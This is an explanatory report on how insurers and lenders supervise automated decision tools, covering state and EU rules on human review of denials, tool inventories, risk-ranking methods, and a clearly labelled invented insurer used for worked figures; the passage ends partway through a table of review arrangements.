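# Human supervision of automated decision tools in insurance and other regulated financial services

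## What the tools do in underwriting, claims and customer service

Human supervision of automated decision tools is everything the people at a financial firm do to keep those tools accurate, fair and lawful. It ranges from reading one claim that a tool has already assessed to shutting a tool down. Insurers, banks and other lenders use artificial intelligence (AI) to assess applicants, settle claims, look for fraud and answer customers' questions, and they remain responsible for the results. In the United States, state insurance regulators set common standards through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Insurers that use AI must still comply with the law on fairness, accuracy and unfair discrimination, according to the NAIC's overview *Artificial Intelligence*, last updated in April 2026. The law also requires a person to take part in some decisions.

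Insurance is useful for studying human supervision of automated tools because an insurer makes the same few kinds of decision many thousands of times a year. That volume makes automation attractive, but it also means that nobody at the firm sees more than a small fraction of what the tools do.

### An application, a claim and a question

Underwriting is the decision whether to insure someone and on what terms. *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023), a memorandum on a survey by ten state regulators, reports that US home insurers' underwriting models most often use roof data, consumer scores, defects detected by software in images, and demographic data. When a householder applies for cover on a house with an old roof, for example, one model may compare the description of the house with an aerial photograph, and another may estimate how likely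 a claim is, before any employee looks at the application. The application is then accepted, refused or referred to a human underwriter. A refusal or a higher price is an adverse decision, meaning one that goes against the customer, and so is a denied or reduced claim.

Two winters later a pipe bursts and the householder files a claim, with photographs and a plumber's invoice. Claims handling means establishing whether the policy covers the loss, how much the insurer owes, and whether anyone else should bear the cost. A triage model sorts the claim by urgency and difficulty, and an image model estimates the damage from the photographs. Another model identifies possible subrogation, where the insurer recovers the payout from whoever caused the loss, perhaps the firm that fitted the pipe. Triage and subrogation were the most common claims uses that Gaffney recorded, at 44 companies each, and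 36 companies used models to evaluate images.

The same claim passes through fraud screening. A model compares it with past claims and gives it a score. A high score sends the claim to an investigator but does not prove that the customer committed fraud. PYMNTS reports that Swiss Re's claims tool generated more than 1,000 fraud alerts in its first year and found hundreds of chances to recover money that human adjusters had missed. The number of alerts does not show how many of those claims were fraudulent, and an honest customer whose claim sets off an alert still has to wait while someone investigates.

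In health insurance, prior authorisation means that a doctor must get the insurer's agreement before giving certain treatments, or the insurer may not pay. A wrong refusal can delay care, whereas a household wrongly refused money for a burst pipe can still be paid later. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) reports that health insurers use AI to check whether medical records are complete, extract information from scanned documents and compare records with clinical criteria. In *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues report that 68% of companies selling individual major medical policies were using or exploring AI to review requests for approval, but only 12% to review them for denial. This gap is only partly reassuring. If a tool can only approve requests, people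 make all the refusals, but they see only the requests the tool did not approve, and knowing this may make them doubtful from the start.

Finally, the householder asks the insurer's chatbot whether the policy covers the ruined kitchen floor. The firm's claims records don't show the exchange, but a mistaken "no" can have the same effect as a denial. If the householder never files a claim because of it, the claims department has no case to review.

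### Support, augment and automate

How much a person does after the tool has run varies widely. NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a draft set of questionnaires for examining insurers, defines the three terms regulators use for this. A tool supports when it provides information without suggesting a decision or action. It augments when it suggests an answer to, or advises, the human making the decision. It automates when no human intervenes.

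Support, augmentation and automation describe how a tool is used, so the same software can fall under any of them. The model that estimates damage from the photographs of the burst pipe does the same arithmetic in all three cases. It supports the handler if it shows an estimate of the repair cost next to the invoice. It augments the handler's work if it proposes a settlement for the handler to accept or change. It automates the decision if the insurer pays the householder that sum with no handler involved.

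Gaffney's survey shows how US home insurers had divided the work by 2023:

| Task | Predominant role of the models |
|---|---|
| Subrogation and claims triage | Over 60% augment |
| Estimating losses from images | Over 60% support |
| Referring claims for fraud investigation | Most augment |
| Underwriting | About half automate, a third support, a sixth augment |

Underwriting was more automated than claims. Many of the underwriting models denied applications automatically or informed denials that people made. However, the underwriting figures are based on fewer models than the claims figures, so Gaffney cautions that some of the detail is less credible.

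NAIC uses the three words to decide which tools deserve attention. Its draft counts a model as having "direct consumer impact" if it augments or automates decisions about consumers, and leaves out models that only support them. This is a sensible way to keep a questionnaire short, but the distinction between support and augmentation is less clear than it looks. A handler who sees a low damage estimate may well settle low, even though the software recommended no settlement amount. An insurer could also move a tool from "augment" to "support" by removing the word "recommended" from the screen, and handlers might behave exactly as before.

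### Three kinds of tool and how each goes wrong

The tools also differ in what they produce, and so in what a mistake looks like.

A predictive model finds patterns in historic data and uses them to predict an outcome, such as the chance that a house will flood or that a claim is fraudulent. It usually produces a number or a category, and its typical error is a wrong score. The score may be wrong because the aerial photograph is three years old and shows the roof before the owner replaced it, or because the applicant is unlike the people in the data. Nothing in the score itself shows that it is wrong, and a single case seldom does either, because a house with a 2% chance of a fire may burn down even if the model was right. But the firm can compare its scores with what happened over many cases. According to EIOPA, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, most of the AI that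 European insurers were using by 2024 was of this traditional type, in which developers train an algorithm on examples with known answers.

Generative AI produces text, images or other content. Examples include chatbots and tools that summarise claim files or draft letters. The typical error is a false statement that sounds accurate, often called a hallucination. NAIC warns of this error, and European insurers surveyed by EIOPA named it more often than any other risk of generative AI. A claim summary might state that the householder had reported an earlier leak when the file contains no such report. The false sentence reads like the true ones around it, so a handler can catch it only by checking the file, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

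An AI agent works through several steps towards a goal without human input at each one. Under the NAIC's definition, agentic AI observes its surroundings, decides what to do next, acts through other software and adjusts to the result. Its typical error is a wrong action that sets off others. Suppose an agent handling the burst pipe misreads a $1,400 invoice as $14,000. If it has access to payments, it may pay the larger sum, close the claim, write to the householder and record a large loss that raises the price at the next renewal. Whoever corrects the invoice figure must then find and undo those four actions as well.

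Real systems combine these kinds of tools. An agent may use a generative model to read the invoice and a predictive model to score the claim for fraud, and errors in either model can affect the agent's output. Insurers can still have a person make the final decision. PYMNTS reports that Allianz Partners, the travel and assistance insurer, used agents to cut claims processing from days to minutes while people continued to make the decisions.

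### How many firms use them

The broadest recent evidence on generative AI comes from EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), published on 2 February, which covers 347 insurers in 25 European countries. They account for an estimated 80% of premiums in the European Union, according to iason's *EIOPA Survey on Generative AI Shows Swift But Cautious Adoption* (2026). About 65% of the insurers used generative AI and another 23% planned to within three years, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026).

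Most insurers were still testing whether an application worked. EIOPA (2026) also reports that 64% of the uses were internal, such as extracting data from invoices or helping underwriters, and 36% were customer-facing. Lehtmets notes that 75% of the customer-facing uses were still proofs of concept.

Few of these uses appear to run without a person. Of the 957 uses that insurers described, 84 (about 9%) were AI agents, and DLA Piper describes most of those as being in early development. Forty-nine of the 84 were for dealing with customers. The number of agents is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because an agent may wait for approval while a simple scoring model refuses applicants without human review. However, *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (Mitton and Smith, 2026) also reports that insurers still treated keeping a person involved as a core principle and had little appetite for agents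 in customer-facing work. *Central Bank Publishes First Insurance Newsletter Of 2026* (Mondaq, 2026) recounts a Central Bank of Ireland survey in which about 85% of the bank's own insurers used AI to some degree, and most of that use was not autonomous. The practice is changing quickly and these figures are already ageing, as EIOPA (2025) launched its survey in May 2025.

The American surveys cover AI more widely and treat each line of insurance separately. NAIC's overview summarises their main results, and Humphreys explains which surveys counted generalised linear models, a long-established statistical technique that combines the effects of factors such as a driver's age into one prediction.

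| Line of insurance | Results published | Insurers responding | Use, plan to use or explore AI | Generalised linear models counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | December 2022 | 193 | 88% | No |
| Home | August 2023 | 194 | 70% | No |
| Life | December 2023 | 161 | 58% | Yes |
| Health | May 2025 | 93 | 92% | Yes |

The percentages in the table are not directly comparable across types of insurer. Health insurers answered more than a year after the others and under a wider definition than home and motor insurers, and either difference could account for part of their lead. The percentages also include firms that were only considering AI. In the health survey, which ran from November 2024 to January 2025, 84% of insurers were already using it (NAIC, 2025). The home survey covered only companies with at least $50 million in national homeowners premiums, so it provides little information about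 small insurers.

According to NAIC, use among the home insurers was most common in claims, at 54%, followed by underwriting and marketing at 47% each, fraud detection at 42% and pricing at 35%. Among motor insurers, the figure for claims was higher, at 70%.

Banks appear to use AI about as widely as insurers do. In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed financial firms in 2024 and found that 94% of international banks and 95% of insurers were using AI.

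### An invented insurer

Published surveys count companies and models but rarely follow cases inside one firm, and supervision is largely about what happens to cases. An invented home insurer can illustrate this. All of its figures are made up and serve only to make the arithmetic concrete.

The invented insurer receives 200,000 home claims a year. A claims tool pays 120,000 of them without human review and sends the other 80,000 to handlers, so it automates 60% of the claims. If the working year is 250 days, the handlers receive an average of 320 claims a day.

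A separate fraud tool, a predictive model, scores all 200,000 claims. A high score sends a claim to a handler, so the 120,000 all scored low enough to pass. A fraudulent claim that wrongly scores low can therefore be paid without a handler seeing it, and an honest claim that wrongly scores high joins the handlers' queue.

The insurer also runs a generative AI chatbot that answers customers' questions about what their policies cover. The chatbot cannot pay or refuse a claim, but it can discourage a customer from making one, and that customer would not be counted among the 200,000.

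This firm is more automated than home insurers were a few years ago. Only two of the companies in Gaffney's survey used AI to determine settlement amounts, and a couple more were researching its use to approve or deny claims. The invented claims tool never denies a claim by itself, but it can still harm a customer by paying too little. If it underpaid 1% of the claims it settled alone (also an invented rate), 1,200 households a year would receive less than the insurer owed them, and no employee would have reviewed their claims.

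## When the law requires a person to decide or review

Most rules on human review apply only to adverse decisions, because legislators worry far more about refusals than about payments. An insurer that overpays loses money, so it has a reason to find the mistake itself, whereas a wrong refusal saves it money and leaves the customer to object. Few laws would therefore stop the hypothetical insurer from paying 120,000 claims a year without an employee looking at them.

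The rules also require very different things. Several American states allow only a person to make certain refusals. European data protection law more often gives customers a right to reach a person after a decision. Insurance supervisors mostly let firms choose which cases a person sees, provided the firms keep effective control of their tools.

### Refusals that only a person may make

The strictest rules govern American health insurers' decisions about medical necessity, meaning whether a patient's condition calls for the treatment. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may do so. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and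 the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

The word "competent" narrows the pool of reviewers, because a dermatologist has a licence but may know too little about spinal surgery to refuse it. The word "delay" may matter as much, because a triage tool that puts doubtful requests in a slower queue holds up care without denying it. The ban covers only denial, delay and modification, which seems to leave insurers free to automate approvals. But the next sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, and a court could read that as covering approvals too.

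The law has two large gaps. It does not apply to refusals on other grounds, such as a policy's exclusion of cosmetic surgery. And state insurance law generally cannot regulate plans in which employers pay for their workers' care themselves, although these plans cover most Americans who have insurance through a job.

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) has a similar effect in two short provisions that do not mention AI. Since 1 July 2026 an insurer's medical director has had to review each medical-necessity denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. An earlier version of the bill would have banned AI denials outright. The wording that replaced it is broader in one respect, because it covers recommendations from nurses and contractors as well as from models. But it sets no minimum time for the review. If a health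 insurer denied 10,000 requests a year (an invented figure), its director would have to review 40 on each of 250 working days, which would take almost seven hours a day at ten minutes each.

The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describes four more laws, which differ in who must take part and how much that person may rely on the tool.

| State | In force | Who decides or reviews a medical-necessity denial | Limit on the tool |
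|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2025 | Licensed physician or professional competent in the clinical issues | May not deny, delay or modify care |
| Washington | 11 June 2026 | Licensed physician or professional acting within their scope of practice | May not be the only thing the insurer relies on |
| Arizona | 1 July 2026 | The insurer's medical director | None specific to AI |
| Iowa | 1 July 2026 | Qualified reviewer or clinical peer, depending on who requested the care | May not be the sole basis for a denial, delay or downgrade |
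| Georgia | 1 January 2027 | Qualified review agent or organisation, with a clinical peer taking part | May not supersede the peer's judgment |
| Utah | 1 January 2027 | A person exercising independent medical judgment | That person may not rely solely on it |

A ban on using AI as the "sole basis" for a decision is the weakest of these limits, because a reviewer who reads the tool's recommendation, glances at the file and agrees has arguably supplied a second basis. Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* describes an Oklahoma bill that would have required a qualified person to review every determination, but not to exercise independent judgment. Requiring independent judgment is better, but a regulator cannot tell from a signature whether the reviewer exercised it. Washington at least requires insurers to report each year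 the percentage of their prior authorisation denials that were made with the help of AI.

Florida came close to extending compulsory review to nearly every kind of insurance. The Florida House of Representatives' *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026), a staff analysis of the bill, describes a version covering most insurers, health maintenance organisations and the carriers that insure employers against workplace injuries. A "qualified human professional" would have had to make every decision to deny a claim or reduce a payment. For a claim over a burst pipe, that meant anyone with authority under the state's insurance code to adjust or deny the claim. This person would have had to analyse the claim independently of any AI system, check the accuracy of the system's output and conclude that the policy did not require payment.

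The House passed a further revision by 108 votes to 0 on 5 March 2026, but the bill died in a Senate committee eight days later, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026). The unanimous vote suggests the idea has wide appeal, though Florida has no such law.

### A right to reach a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies to every industry. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan or an insurance claim would normally qualify. A firm may automate such a decision if a contract with the customer makes that necessary, if the customer explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. When the firm relies on contract or consent, it must let the customer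 ask for a person to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. The exceptions are narrower for health data, where the firm needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

An obvious way to avoid the word "solely" is to have a clerk sign whatever the software produces. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a version of this problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. The agency explained its method only in outline, and argued that it only supplied information while the lender made the decision.

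The court held that an agency makes an automated decision by producing a score if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise customers would have no way to get an explanation, because the agency would not owe one if it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain a calculation it had not made. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so a firm must comply whether or not a customer complains.

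The reasoning matters to insurers that buy scores from vendors. A fraud score that only sends a claim to an investigator is probably not a decision, because the investigation takes place before the claim is decided. But if handlers refuse almost every claim above a certain score, the vendor may be making the decision. The judgment does not specify what percentage of claims handlers would have to refuse for this to be the case.

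Britain has since loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, allows a firm to automate most significant decisions if it tells the customer and lets them respond, reach a person and contest the outcome. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use health data or other sensitive data. A decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". To judge this, a firm must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

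The Act does not define "meaningful". Older guidance from European data protection authorities suggests a workable test, which requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. A claims handler would fail this test if they saw the score but not the file, or if they needed a manager's permission to disagree with the tool.

The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of their data. Under the directive, a borrower no longer has to show that the software decided alone.

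Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was written to give consumers a similar right to appeal an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 while it debated a narrower law, so a lender has to confirm which text is in force before building a process around it. Insurers in the state mainly have to follow a separate statute on discrimination.

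### Oversight without a compulsory reviewer

The EU's AI Act regulates systems more than individual decisions. For high-risk uses, the company that builds a system must design it so that people can understand its output, disregard that output and stop the system. The firm using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The two financial uses classed as high-risk are judging individuals' creditworthiness and assessing risk or setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

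These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union adopted an amendment that moved their start date for such uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Mondaq's *IA Act banque et assurance* notes that the postponement does not change the duties themselves, which include logging, risk management and human oversight. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that the new date is fixed, so firms should not plan on another extension.

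A system that a lender puts into service before December 2027 comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore use an old scoring model for years without being subject to the duties, but it would have to go without major improvements.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) defines "high-risk" narrowly. It excludes tools for home and motor insurance, as well as tools that handle health insurance claims, because the Commission treats checking a claim as distinct from assessing or pricing a risk. That reading of the text is defensible, but the result is odd if the aim is to rank tools by harm, since a refused claim for surgery can hurt a patient more than a higher premium. Tools for mortgages and ordinary loans are high-risk, but a tool meant solely for travel loans or premium credit cards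 is not. A credit tool is also excluded if its main purpose is detecting fraud, but a life or health insurance pricing tool with a fraud feature remains high-risk. The guidelines are a draft dated May 2026, so a firm whose tool is close to one of these boundaries would be unwise to rely on them.

EIOPA's *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Risk Management*, published in August 2025, explains how existing European insurance law applies to AI that is neither banned nor high-risk. It creates no new duties. An insurer should first assess how much harm a tool could do, then match its data checks, records, explanations and human oversight to that risk. It remains responsible for tools it buys from others. The Opinion does not require a person to review any particular case, so the invented insurer, if it were European, could keep paying small claims automatically. It would have to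 justify that choice, perhaps by showing that it checks a sample of the payments.

The American counterpart is the NAIC's *Model Bulletin on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers*, adopted in December 2023. About half the states have since issued it in some form. It explains how a regulator will apply existing laws against unfair trade practices and unfair claims handling, and is not itself a statute. Regulators expect insurers to have a written programme for using AI, with senior managers accountable to the board for it. They may also ask for evidence, and the NAIC has drafted a common questionnaire for this purpose. How strict a tool's controls should be depends partly on how much people take part in the final decision, so a firm that removes the claims handler from that decision should expect to do more testing.

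Colorado goes further for insurers. A 2021 statute, Senate Bill 21-169, forbids them to use outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics. The state's insurance division used the statute to issue detailed governance rules for life insurers in 2023, and extended them to private motor and health insurers, but not home insurers, in October 2025.

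Britain holds named individuals responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager at a bank or insurer has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in an area the manager is responsible for, regulators can act against the manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The senior manager responsible for claims cannot shift the blame to a software vendor. "Reasonable steps" are harder to define when the manager must rely on specialists to explain how a model works.

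### The dispute over compulsory review

Supporters of compulsory review want a qualified person to answer for each denial. Representative Julie Willoughby, who sponsored Arizona's bill, told Fox News that a refusal must come from a licensed physician, "not an anonymous program". Supporters argue that a clinician may notice something about the patient that general criteria miss, and that a professional who could lose their licence has a reason to look. An analysis for the California State Assembly adds that AI can reinforce human bias while making it appear mathematically neutral.

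Doctors' organisations have led the campaign to require human review. The California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 physicians, sponsored SB 1120, according to the California State Senate. The Arizona Medical Association called for Arizona's bill in *Physicians Warn of AI-driven Medical Claim Denials, Urge Legislators to Act* (2025). Doctors know how denials affect patients, but they also earn money from the treatments that insurers refuse.

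Insurers reply that the law already holds them liable for a wrongful denial, however they reached it. This argument has some merit. According to the Florida House of Representatives' analysis, the state's insurance code does not regulate AI, but its penalties for breaking the claims rules include fines, restitution and the loss of an insurer's licence. But liability depends on someone noticing the error. KFF, a health policy research organisation, has found that people with plans bought through the federal marketplace appeal fewer than 1% of denied claims, so most wrong denials in that market are unlikely to cost the insurer anything.

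Some health insurers also deny that the problem exists. Cigna's chief executive told Congress in January 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial", according to WUSF's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* (2026). If that is true, a law requiring a person to make each denial should require little change at Cigna.

The objection that review slows payment is stronger for some lines of insurance than for others. Florida's bill did not require review of full payments, so householders paid in full would have waited no longer. Reduced payments would have needed review. Suppose the invented insurer pays less than the householder asked on 30% of the 120,000 claims it pays automatically (the 30% is also invented), and that each of those counts as a reduction. Handlers would then have 36,000 more claims a year to review, or 144 a working day on top of the present 320, an increase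 of 45%. Many of these reductions would be simple arithmetic, such as subtracting a $1,000 deductible, and review by a qualified professional would add almost nothing to them.

Compulsory review can also fail to ensure that anyone examines the claim. In 2023 ProPublica reported, from internal Cigna documents, that the company's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, and a spokesperson told WUSF that its denial process "is not powered by AI". Doctors had signed the denials, which is a reason to prefer laws that specify what the reviewer must read, such as California's, to laws that specify only who must sign.

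On balance, the case for requiring a person to review decisions is strong for medical necessity, where refusals involve judgment and delaying care may do lasting harm. It is much weaker for routine home claims, where an insurer can still pay later what it owes and could check a well-chosen sample instead of every claim.

WUSF reports that a December 2025 executive order seeks to override most state rules on AI, although governors and legislators of both parties want to keep theirs. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Arizona's statute may also be harder to challenge as a restriction on AI, because it places a duty on a doctor and does not mention software.

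### One denied health claim and one refused loan

Suppose a doctor asks a health insurer to approve spinal surgery, and the insurer's tool finds no record of the physiotherapy that its clinical criteria require first. In California, the insurer cannot refuse the request on that finding alone. A clinician competent in spinal cases must read the file and decide within five business days of receiving the necessary information, or within 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to health. If the clinician refuses, the insurer must give the patient the reasons and criteria in writing, and give the requesting doctor the clinician's name and direct telephone number. The doctor can then call to explain, for example, that the patient had the physiotherapy at another clinic.

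In Arizona the medical director would review the refusal. If the policy excluded spinal surgery, both states' medical-necessity rules would probably not apply, and the patient would rely on ordinary claims law.

In Europe, the draft guidelines would leave this tool outside the high-risk category, but Article 22 would still apply. Because the file contains health data, the insurer could automate the refusal only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest. Having a person decide would usually be simpler, as long as that person really considers the file.

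Suppose a bank in the EU refuses a €10,000 loan after buying a low score from a credit agency, and a clerk signs the letter. If the clerk refuses 990 of every 1,000 applicants with such a score, the bank will struggle to deny that it draws strongly on the score. The agency would then need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR to produce the score. The 990 refusals do not prove that the clerk is careless, since the score may be right about most of those people. The ten approvals are more informative, because they give the bank some evidence of real review if the clerk saw payslips that the agency lacked and had the authority to lend on the strength of them.

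The borrower can also ask for an explanation and a fresh review under the consumer credit directive. From December 2027, the AI Act's oversight duties will also apply to the scoring system if it is new or significantly redesigned. These duties would apply even if the loan were for a holiday, because under the draft guidelines they depend on the system's intended purpose rather than the individual loan, and a credit agency's general score is also used for mortgages and ordinary loans.

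A British lender could automate the same refusal if it told the borrower about the automated decision and made a person available on request. An American lender would have to give the borrower specific reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending, but federal law would not require anyone at the lender to look at the application again.

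## Ranking the tools by risk and deciding which cases a person reviews

Where the law does not require a person to decide, the firm chooses which cases its employees review. To choose well, it first needs to know which tools it has. This can be difficult because much of an insurer's AI comes inside software it bought for other reasons.

### Building the inventory

An inventory lists a firm's AI tools, with the use, risk level and responsible person for each. American insurance regulators increasingly want to see one. In version 5.0 of the draft AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, NAIC (2026) requests each model's name, what it does, the wider task it belongs to, the department that uses it, its effects on consumers and on the insurer's finances, and its inherent risk, which is the risk before accounting for controls such as human review. If ratings took controls into account, an insurer could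 rate its claims tool low-risk because handlers check the output, then later use that rating to justify removing the handlers.

The NAIC's list omits the responsible person. A firm should add a column for this, since Mondaq advises insurers to be ready to show regulators who is accountable for each system. The draft's separate questions on high-risk models suggest other useful columns, including the version number, the vendor, the model's known limits, the date of the last test, and whether the tool supports, augments or automates decisions.

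A piece of software with several uses may need a row for each. Suppose the invented insurer's claims tool pays 120,000 claims on its own and suggests settlements to handlers for the other 80,000. A single row labelled "claims tool" would hide the fact that the first use automates decisions while the second augments the handlers' work.

State bank regulators have published a good method for finding AI inside vendors' products. In September 2026, their national association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, released a voluntary framework for examining banks and other lenders. When a firm denies using AI or gives an unclear answer, examiners should consider checking its lists of vendors and software, its approved tools and any recent product changes, according to Mondaq's *State Financial Regulators Release AI Supervisory Framework*. A firm can run the same check on itself. Recent changes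 deserve the most attention, because a vendor can add a summarising feature to claims software that an insurer has used for ten years, and no purchase order will record it. Alabama will add the framework to its bank examinations from 2027, according to The National Law Review's *Alabama Banking Department Letter Previews AI Framework for 2027 Examinations*.

Sakthivel (2025), in a guide for the insurance trade associations LIMRA and LOMA, calls these embedded features "inadvertent AI" and treats them as generally low-risk when they come from an established company such as Microsoft or Adobe. But the vendor's reputation is a poor guide to the risk of a particular use. For example, a handler who settles a claim from an AI office assistant's summary of the file is using the assistant as a claims tool.

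A list of the firm's software will not reveal a handler who pastes claim notes into a free chatbot. *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (The Legal 500, 2026) reports that Michigan's regulator encourages even firms that have decided against AI to set a policy on employees' use of it. Since a policy doesn't reveal what employees are actually doing, the firm can also check network records and expense claims, and ask each team which tasks have become quicker lately, preferably with a promise not to punish honest answers. An approved tool for the same job will probably work better than a ban, because the handler had a reason for using the chatbot.

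Industry groups and regulators disagree about how far this search should go. The Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes a later draft, which the NAIC's working group planned to present for adoption in mid-November 2026. The draft includes questions about how insurers discover unsanctioned AI and how they decide that a general-purpose tool has become high-risk. Industry groups objected that the questions could cover routine office software, but the working group kept them. The objection has some merit, because an inventory that lists every spelling checker is hard to use. One workable rule is to list a general-purpose tool as soon as anyone uses its output in a decision about a customer.

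### Ranking the tools

In August 2026 Edin Imsirovic, a director at AM Best, a credit rating agency that specialises in insurers, gave the NAIC's working group five factors for judging a tool's risk. They are not part of AM Best's rating criteria, and Imsirovic offered them only for discussion. The slides, which NAIC (2026) published with the meeting papers, put a question to each factor:

- **Importance of the decision:** how directly does the output affect a customer or a financial result?
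- **Autonomy:** does the system assist a person, inform a decision or carry it out?
- **Explainability:** can the insurer reconstruct why the system produced a particular output?
- **Speed of change:** how quickly can gradual drift or a vendor's update alter the results?
- **Dependence on a vendor:** how far can the insurer test and override the system itself?

The list does not include the type of technology. A predictive model that sets premiums may need stricter control than an AI agent that updates addresses. Imsirovic also plotted eight insurance tools on a chart of impact against autonomy. An underwriting research assistant is low on both. Claim summaries for adjusters have more impact but leave a person in charge, and that person needs enough time, information and authority to question them. Agents that route and pay claims, and systems that make underwriting decisions alone, are high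 on both and need the strictest control.

Speed of change is the easiest of the five to underestimate, because a tool can change while the model inside it stays the same. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which advanced models attempted multi-step cyberattacks. Giving the models ten times as much computing power to work with improved their performance by 59%, without retraining. An insurer that approves a model and later gives it more computing power, or access to payments, is using a tool it has not assessed.

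EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) has a longer list of criteria, most of which concern how much harm a tool could do. They include the number of customers affected, whether any are vulnerable, the sensitivity of the data, the tool's autonomy and the risk of discrimination. The list also covers whether the law makes the insurance compulsory, and whether a failure could interrupt the insurer's business or damage its finances. EIOPA deals with speed of change and dependence on a vendor elsewhere in the Opinion, not among these impact criteria.

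The two lists work best together. EIOPA's criteria measure the stakes better, because AM Best's "importance" does not distinguish a tool that affects 50 customers from one that affects 50,000. But AM Best's last three factors give a better indication of how easily a mistake could be missed or how hard it could be to correct.

EIOPA also accepts that extra human oversight can compensate when a firm cannot fully explain a tool and has no suitable alternative. This works only if the reviewer has other evidence. A handler can check an unexplained damage estimate against a plumber's invoice, but can check an unexplained fraud score only against the claim itself, which may look ordinary.

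The CSBS worksheet for lenders also includes the harm from an outage. If the invented insurer's claims tool stopped working, handlers who already deal with 320 claims a day would have to take on another 480.

Ranking the invented insurer's three tools requires some more invented facts. The insurer built the claims tool with simple methods and changes it once a year. It rents the fraud tool from a vendor that updates it every three months. The chatbot runs on another company's language model, which can change at any time.

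| Factor | Claims tool | Fraud tool | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of the decision | High: sets what the household receives | Medium: determines who waits for a handler | Medium: may put a customer off claiming |
| Autonomy | High: pays 120,000 claims alone | Medium: a handler decides the claims it flags | High: answers without an employee |
| Difficulty of explaining | Low | Medium | High |
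| Speed of change | Low | Medium | High |
| Dependence on a vendor | Low | High | High |

The claims tool should rank first, even though the chatbot has the most "high" ratings. The last three factors describe how hard a tool is to control, which matters in proportion to the harm the tool can do. The claims tool can do more harm than the chatbot because it determines what 120,000 households receive.

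The chatbot ranks second and the fraud tool third, but their order is a closer call. Imsirovic counts a chatbot that answers common questions among the lower-stakes uses. Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, told the same meeting that an employee can correct a chatbot's false answer, whereas a firm might never recover from an agent that deleted its claims records. Reversibility is a good test, and the NAIC's draft includes a question on it. But an employee can correct this chatbot's false answer only after learning of it, which may never happen if the customer doesn't claim. Claims flagged by the fraud tool at least reach a handler. The gap is smaller under EIOPA's criteria, because the fraud tool scores all 200,000 claims and could treat some groups of customers worse than others. If handlers refused nearly every claim it flagged, the fraud tool should move up to second.

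Some firms prefer to rank tools by adding up points. Sakthivel's method gives a tool 0 to 3 points on each of six attributes: business area, effect on people, autonomy, explainability, data sensitivity, and control over the vendor and the model. A total of 0 to 6 means minimal risk, 7 to 10 limited, 11 to 14 high, and 15 to 18 unacceptable, with possible exceptions. In Sakthivel's examples, an underwriting triage tool scores 11, fraud detection 9, and a customer service chatbot 7.

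Points make rankings consistent between departments, but adding them lets a good score on one attribute offset a bad one on another. For example, a tool that automatically refuses home insurance based on public property records would get the maximum of 9 points for business area, effect on people and autonomy. If the insurer built the tool and could explain it fully, it would get only one more point, for using public data, and its total of 10 would make it "limited risk". The guide also rates fraud detection as high-risk in its decision tree but limited-risk in its scored example. Sakthivel encourages firms to adapt the scoring, and it seems essential to put any tool that can make an adverse decision alone in the top tier, whatever its total.

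### Four ways to arrange human review

Imsirovic told the regulators that insurers' most consistent answer to questions about governance is that a human is in the loop. That could mean a doctor reading every file or a clerk checking ten files a month. A firm has four main options for human review, which it can combine.

| Arrangement | Suits | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Review before every decision | Small numbers of serious decisions that are hard to undo | Mistakes that hurried reviewers approve |
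| Review of adverse decisions only | Tools whose worst mistake is a wrong refusal | Overpayments, undetected fraud and customers who never claim |
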